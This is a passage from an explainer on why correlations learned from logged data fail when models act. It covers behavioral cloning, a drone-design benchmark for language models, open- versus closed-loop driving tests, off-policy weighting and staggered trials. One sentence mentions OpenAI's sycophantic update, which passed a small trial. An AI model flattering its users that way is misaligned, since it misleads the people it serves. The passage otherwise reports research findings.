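Other studies of cloning have found less benefit from scale. In *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026), average performance peaked at 46.3 percent with 95 million parameters and fell to 36.1 percent with 320 million. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) reports that a larger dataset can make a clone perform worse, and that overfitting often helps. Codevilla and colleagues had seen their driving clones get worse with more data and suspected a bias in the data, but the newer paper found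 the effect even when the smaller and larger datasets came from the same distribution. One hypothesis for why overfitting helps is that an overfitted clone copies the most similar recorded motion, which keeps it close to the recorded situations.

Scale also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn correctly from interventions in its training data. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained small language models on simulated worlds. In one training condition, a model with 25 million parameters got the effect backwards in 19 of 50 worlds, and one with a billion parameters did so in 14 of 44.

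The damage from a hidden cause depends partly on its strength and on the length of the task. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* tests a four-legged robot with a compass that the wind disturbs. With the disturbance reduced to 15 percent, ordinary imitators did about as well as causal ones in a medium-sized maze. In a large maze, the best ordinary imitator succeeded 21.2 percent of the time and the best causal one at least 51.8 percent, because small errors had longer to compound. A model can therefore seem reliable on short tasks and fail on long ones, even when the hidden cause is the same.

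### Language models that design drones

Large language models are trained on text about confounding and selection bias, so a fair test is whether they recognize these problems without being told to look for them. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 30 models design drones. Each model sets the strength of seven parts, tests up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, and submits a final design for a fleet of 1,000. It can inspect damage only on the drones that return.

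In one family of scenarios, a working antenna reveals the drone's position to the enemy. Bad weather destroys some antennas, and the drones that lose theirs are more likely to survive, so the agent finds that many returning drones have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antennas makes the drones easier to find, even though it seems the obvious response to the damage. In the other family, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and their chance of failure, so altitude appears to matter more than it does.

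| Design chosen by | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.5, standard reasoning | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 65.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 30 models | 68.0% |
| Optimal design, depending on the scenario | 78–85% |

Giving a model more time to reason made no consistent difference, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 didn't beat Opus 4.5. Each agent also wrote a report explaining its design, and the graders credited only 5 to 7 percent of sessions with causal reasoning. The graders were language models and agreed only moderately on this point, so the survival rates are more reliable evidence.

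When the agents received a balanced sample of drones instead of only the survivors, average survival rose from 63.8 to 72.5 percent. In early runs, a software fault let some agents read the scenario's internal name, which could include the word "trap". Survival in those runs was on average 18.5 percentage points higher than after Chen and colleagues fixed the fault. The models were apparently much better at using a hint about the hidden mechanism than at discovering it themselves.

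The 30 models tested in CausalGame differ in many ways besides size, so the results don't isolate the effect of scale. Still, if general ability were enough, the models that lead other tests should also have led this one, but CausalGame scores had a correlation below 0.35 with scores on most of those tests. The results date from July 2026, and no scores for newer models seem to be public. Models have improved quickly since then, so the current gap may be smaller.

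A later test, *Causal Discovery Bench* (November 2026), points to a similar weakness. In it, 13 models had to identify the direct causes of an outcome with a limited budget for observations and interventions. Among the errors they could attribute, the researchers traced 94.4 percent in linear systems and 84.5 percent in nonlinear ones to the design of the experiments. The models mostly drew reasonable conclusions from the evidence they had, but they didn't collect the evidence they needed. Lampinen and colleagues showed that reading about experiments can be enough in small systems, but it has not yet made these models good at designing experiments.

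### Which of the four changes scale can address

Scale helps most when acting leads a model into new situations. A larger and more varied dataset covers more of these situations, and a more accurate model makes fewer of the mistakes that lead to them. Variety matters more than amount. Ross and colleagues found that extra laps by a careful driver did not improve their kart's driving. Yue and colleagues supplemented their large dataset with recordings of people taking over when a model trained to imitate people got stuck, although these made up less than 1 percent of the data.

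When an AI acts, it can break the link between an action and the reasons people had for taking it. The benefit of a larger model and more data then depends on whether the data includes those reasons. A larger driving model trained on more examples will learn to ignore the brake light if the obstacle is visible. But more medical records will reproduce the same misleading survival rates if doctors never record how ill their patients look. A language model might still get the right answer if it has read about a randomized trial of the treatment, but this helps only with questions that someone has already tested. Otherwise, the model would have to run its own trial.

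How people adapt to a new policy is harder to cover with data. Training on many policies helped in Xu's simulated economies, but a real society has tried only a few. A large model may be able to predict some of people's reactions from what it has learned about what they want. The evidence for this is modest so far, and no historical record shows how people behave after years of living with capable AI systems.

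Scale doesn't solve the problem when models change their successors' training data, and it can make the problem worse. In Taori and Hashimoto's analysis of photo tags, the upper limit on the bias rises with the model's error and with the share of photos it tags. Suppose a better model halves the error from 1 percentage point to 0.5, but is so popular that it tags 19 photos for every one a person tags, up from four. The limit then doubles from 5 points to 10.

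## How to test whether a learned correlation will survive use

Accuracy on held-out records doesn't show how well a model will act, and a change that improves its predictions can make its actions worse. Some of the clearest evidence comes from self-driving cars, because researchers can test the same planner in two ways. *Open-loop testing* compares the path it plans with the path a human driver took. In *closed-loop testing*, the planner drives a simulated car and has to handle the situations its own steering leads to.

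### Planners that predict well and drive badly

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues ran both tests on nuPlan, a simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of recorded driving (*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023). The table gives scores out of 100, with other vehicles moving as they did in the recordings.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
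| Simple rules for following a lane and the car ahead | 38 | 76 |
| Small network that receives only the lane's center line and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 |
| Rules plus a short simulation of several options | 42 | 93 |
| The same, plus a network that adjusts the plan beyond the next two seconds | 84 | 93 |

Of all the planners compared, the small network was the best at predicting the human's path (the open-loop score) and the worst at driving in simulation (the closed-loop score). The planner in the last row doubled its open-loop score without driving any differently, because the simulated car follows only the first two seconds of each plan. When a version of the small network without the center line was also given the car's last two seconds of motion, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72 and its closed-loop score fell from 50 to 34. Extra history had hurt other models trained by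 imitation in the same way.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found a similar problem in nuScenes, then a standard dataset for planners that work from camera images. A small network that received the car's speed, acceleration, turning and route command but no camera images missed the human's path by 0.35 meters on average, while UniAD, a leading planner that uses cameras, missed it by 0.46 meters. Nearly three quarters of the data shows cars driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually correct. The network without cameras crossed the edge of the road more often than UniAD, but the usual scores didn't measure this.

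Newer open-loop tests are better at predicting closed-loop driving. NAVSIM leaves out the easiest scenes and scores a four-second plan on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published open-loop results with scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. Distance from the human's path did not correlate significantly with Bench2Drive driving scores across seven planners, but NAVSIM scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with them across eight. The largest exception was a very cautious planner that came third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive, which penalizes driving too slowly.

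A planner can do well on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place, which shows the road but not the other cars. The planner scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. One reason is that the car's speed and acceleration at the start of each test come from the human driver. If the human had already begun to brake for a red light, the planner can keep braking without seeing the light.

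That clue disappears once the planner's own actions determine the car's speed. On 14 NAVSIM scenes in another simulator, the two versions scored about the same in open loop (86.6 with cameras and 87.1 without), but in closed loop they scored 88.2 with cameras and 72.3 without. On Bench2Drive, where every car starts from a standstill, the version with cameras completed 30.5 percent of routes without a violation, and the version without cameras completed 9.5 percent.

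*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) reported that leading driving planners can't reliably turn a corner. On NAVSIM, four planners' plans for turns succeeded 86 to 95 percent of the time. When six leading planners, including those four, controlled the car in three realistic simulators, they completed 36 percent of turns on average. To find out why, the researchers chose turns that three models could complete and rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to the junction. This made the models fail about a fifth to a third of the turns, depending on the model. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error rescued about half of the failed turns the researchers tried it on.

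DAgger addresses these compounding errors, and it helped here too. Gao and colleagues trained a lane-keeping model that could complete 19 percent of the turns in one simulator. Training it on human driving records raised this to 51 percent, and then having it drive and learn how to return to the human's line raised it to 76 percent. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the completion rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators.

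The choice of test also matters when developers decide whether to release an update. *ContinualDrive* (2026) applied two open-loop release rules to 12 updated versions of a planner, and each rule approved six. Every approved version scored lower than the original in closed-loop tests, although the drop was statistically clear in only three.

Closed-loop tests can detect the effects of new situations. They can sometimes also detect a broken link between actions and the reasons for them, but only if the simulator includes those reasons. If human drivers braked when they heard a horn and the simulator has no horns, a planner that never brakes for horns will pass. A failed test also doesn't show what caused the failure. Yue and colleagues found that their video-game clones had good offline scores but played poorly, and traced much of the problem to image processing. The training videos had been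 compressed and the live images hadn't.

### Simulated drivers who can react

The simplest way to simulate traffic is to replay a recording of it, but the recorded cars don't react to the planner. If the planner brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may drive into it. Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If another driver slowed down because the human edged forward, that driver slows down in the replay even when the planner waits at the line.

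For *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 scenarios in which a car departs from its recorded path in a way that should make others react. Replayed traffic can't react, and it hit the car in 83 percent of them. A replayed human drive also does badly when a simulator adds vehicles that weren't in the recording, because the replayed car can't avoid them. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, the human drive scored 0.88 without added vehicles and 0.15 with them.

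Many simulators therefore use traffic that follows simple rules, such as keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Dauner and colleagues call these drivers unrealistically passive. The choice of traffic can change a planner's result. *CaRL* (2025) reports that planners trained by imitation did reasonably well in replayed traffic but struggled in traffic that reacted by simple rules, while a planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 91.3 in the first and 90.6 in the second. According to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026), Hagedorn and colleagues replaced rule-based drivers with learned ones and found that the rule-based traffic had inflated planners' results and that the planners' rankings changed.

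Learned drivers also need testing, and researchers usually check whether they resemble real traffic. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realism as matching the full range of human behavior. Each simulator in the competition produces 32 possible continuations of a recorded scene, and its score depends on how probable the real continuation is, judging by those 32. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also compares the variety of paths and how close cars came to colliding. Its learned drivers hit the test car in 1.45 percent of cases, compared with 1.53 percent in replayed traffic and 2.33 percent for rule-based drivers.

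This kind of check has the same weakness as open-loop testing, because the recordings show only how people reacted to what the human driver did. When Zhang and colleagues let a simulation model called SMART control every car, it caused 0.0125 collisions with the test car per scenario. When the test car departed from the recording on its own, the figure rose to 0.142, about 11 times as high. A refined version of SMART was more realistic but slightly worse at reacting. Realism alone therefore doesn't show that simulated drivers will respond sensibly to a new planner.

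Avoiding collisions is a low standard for a planner. Real people may treat a driverless car differently from a human driver, and their habits may change over years. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests planners against cautious, normal and aggressive traffic, which shows how much a planner depends on one style of driving. Reactive simulation can reveal problems with people's immediate responses, but it will miss slow changes in their habits unless the designers already know what to simulate.

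### Reweighting logs of random choices

Some systems make part of their choices at random, for example when a website varies which advertisement it shows. Their logs can be used for *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how well a new policy would have done without running it. The standard formula is *inverse-propensity weighting*:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_log(aᵢ | xᵢ)

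For each of the n records, xᵢ is the situation, aᵢ the action and rᵢ the result. π_log is the probability that the old system would choose that action in that situation, and π_new is the probability that the new policy would. If the new policy would take an action twice as often as the old system did in that situation, each record of that action counts double.

Take the earlier hospital, where the treatment helped everyone but looked harmful because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. Suppose that a computer had assigned the treatment by lottery instead, with a 90 percent chance for severe cases and a 10 percent chance for mild ones, and had logged each patient's chance. Of 2,000 patients, half of them severe cases, the records would contain these treated patients:

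| Logged chance of treatment | Patients treated | Survivors | Survivors after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 540 | 540 / 0.9 = 600 |
| 10% | 100 | 95 | 95 / 0.1 = 950 |

The estimated survival rate if everyone received treatment is (600 + 950) / 2,000, or 77.5 percent, which is correct. The analyst doesn't need to know who was severely ill, because the logged chances contain all the information about severity that affected the choice.

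If doctors had made the decisions and recorded neither severity nor probabilities, an analyst could only estimate that half of all patients receive treatment. Dividing all 635 survivors by 0.5 gives 1,270 out of 2,000, or 63.5 percent, the same misleading figure as before. Most records of human behavior have this limitation, since people don't make choices by lottery and record the probabilities.

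The method is also imprecise when the new policy favors actions that were rare in the log. Each survivor in the second row counts as ten people, so five more deaths there would lower the estimate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with less than 0.3 in the first row. For a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. If the old system chose between two actions by coin toss 20 times in a row, only about one run in a million would match a new policy that makes no random choices. Analysts often cap the weights to reduce this noise, but a cap of 5 in the hospital example would lower the estimate to 53.8 percent. Weighting cannot estimate the results of an action the old system never took.

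The classic account is *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013), which grew out of work on the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The researchers deliberately randomized some of the system's settings so that they could use its logs to estimate the effects of other settings. They distinguished uncertainty caused by having too few records, which more data reduces, from uncertainty caused by trying some settings too rarely, which only more randomization reduces. They also pointed out that advertisers change their bids in response to a new policy, and that estimating this response required an economic model as well as the reweighted click data.

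Off-policy evaluation can detect a broken link between actions and hidden reasons if the system logged the probabilities of its actions. It can assess new situations only if they occur in the log. It can't predict how people will adapt or how the new policy will change later training data.

### Trials that are too small to show the effect

A randomized trial uses a lottery to decide who gets the new model and who keeps the old system. The lottery removes the influence of hidden reasons, and the model has to deal with the situations its own actions create, so a trial can detect both problems directly. Developers often begin with a small share of users and expand in steps, which limits the damage if something goes wrong.

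Small trials can miss rare harms. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 90 percent chance that it won't happen in the first 1,000. OpenAI's trial of its sycophantic update with a small number of users also looked good, although the problem there was partly what the company measured.

A different problem arises when the effect on each person depends on how many others have the model. Imagine 1,000 commuters on a wide main road that takes 30 minutes however busy it is. A shortcut takes 15 minutes, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it. A new navigation app sends all its users down the shortcut.

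| Share of commuters with the app | Time on the shortcut | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.2 minutes | 14.8 minutes |
| 50% | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100% | 35 minutes | −5 minutes |

A trial with 1 percent of commuters would correctly show a large benefit, and repeating it with another 1 percent would confirm the result. But giving everyone the app would make them all late. A gradual rollout would reveal the decline if someone compared the benefit at each step. Even then, other things change between steps, and at 100 percent nobody is left without the app to compare with.

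A better design randomly assigns whole areas to have different shares of people treated. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) used this design to study help for young job seekers in 235 areas of France. Those who received help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but partly at the expense of job seekers who didn't receive it. A trial within a single area would have counted both the gain and the loss as benefits, because it measures the difference between the two groups.

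A trial can detect people adapting to a model only if it lasts long enough for them to learn how the model behaves, and if they believe the change is permanent. A company that tries a new pricing rule for two weeks may mostly measure how customers respond to a temporary sale.

A model's effects on later training data are the easiest to miss in a trial. Under Taori and Hashimoto's formula, the eventual bias is at most 1.01 times the model's error if the model produces 1 percent of the new data, and at most five times the error if it produces 80 percent. To detect this effect, developers would have to give the trial group its own copy of the model and retrain that copy only on the group's data, preferably several times.

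### Comparing hospitals, cities and simulators

If nobody can run a trial, differences between existing groups of records may help. An *invariance test* fits the same relation in several environments, such as hospitals, cities or years, and checks whether it stays the same. The correlation between shorts and ice cream would fail, because it differs between sunny and cloudy towns. (Economists' tests of whether a relation survived a change of policy apply this idea across time.)

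The result depends on how the environments differ. Here is the original hospital again, with two others where the treatment works equally well.

| Hospital | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: half the cases are severe, doctors treat mostly those | 63.5% | 85% | −21.5 points |
| Fewer severe cases (30%), same treatment habits | 67.2% | 87.7% | −20.5 points |
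| Half the cases are severe, doctors treat at random | 77.5% | 65% | +12.5 points |

Someone comparing the first two hospitals might well conclude that the treatment is reliably harmful. The mistake shows up only at the third hospital, because its doctors choose differently. A model that takes over the decisions also changes how actions are chosen, so environments where people choose in the same way provide little evidence about whether the correlation will hold.

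The planner without cameras is a real example. Löwens and colleagues tested whether the original planner had merely memorized the test locations by retraining it without any data from Pittsburgh and testing it there. It scored slightly higher than before (42.7 compared with 39.0), so memorized locations were probably not the explanation. But comparing cities can't reveal the clue in the car's initial speed, because human drivers in every city start braking before they reach a red light.

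Comparing simulators was more informative. Gao and colleagues tested five models, each with a "home" simulator that its developers had used to train it or report its results. The models completed an average of 64 percent of turns in their home simulators and 36 percent in the other two. One planner completed 68 percent of turns in one simulator and 9 percent in another. A single closed-loop test can therefore also be misleading.

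Some methods build the test into training, so that a model learns only relations that hold in every environment. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) tried this on images of colored digits. In both training sets the color usually indicated the correct label, though more reliably in one than in the other, and in the test images the relation was reversed. A model trained the ordinary way relied on color and got 17 percent of the test images right, while a model trained with their method got 67 percent.

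The advantage has been hard to reproduce on more realistic data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well on average. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved that the method can fail badly unless the new data is similar enough to the training data.

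In principle, an invariance test can detect any of the four changes, but only if the change has already occurred in some of the environments and not in others. Records from places where a model already makes the decisions are therefore especially useful. A hospital that plans to adopt a model could compare its own records with those of a hospital that has used it for several years. Patients and staff there have had time to adjust, and some of the data already reflects the model's decisions.
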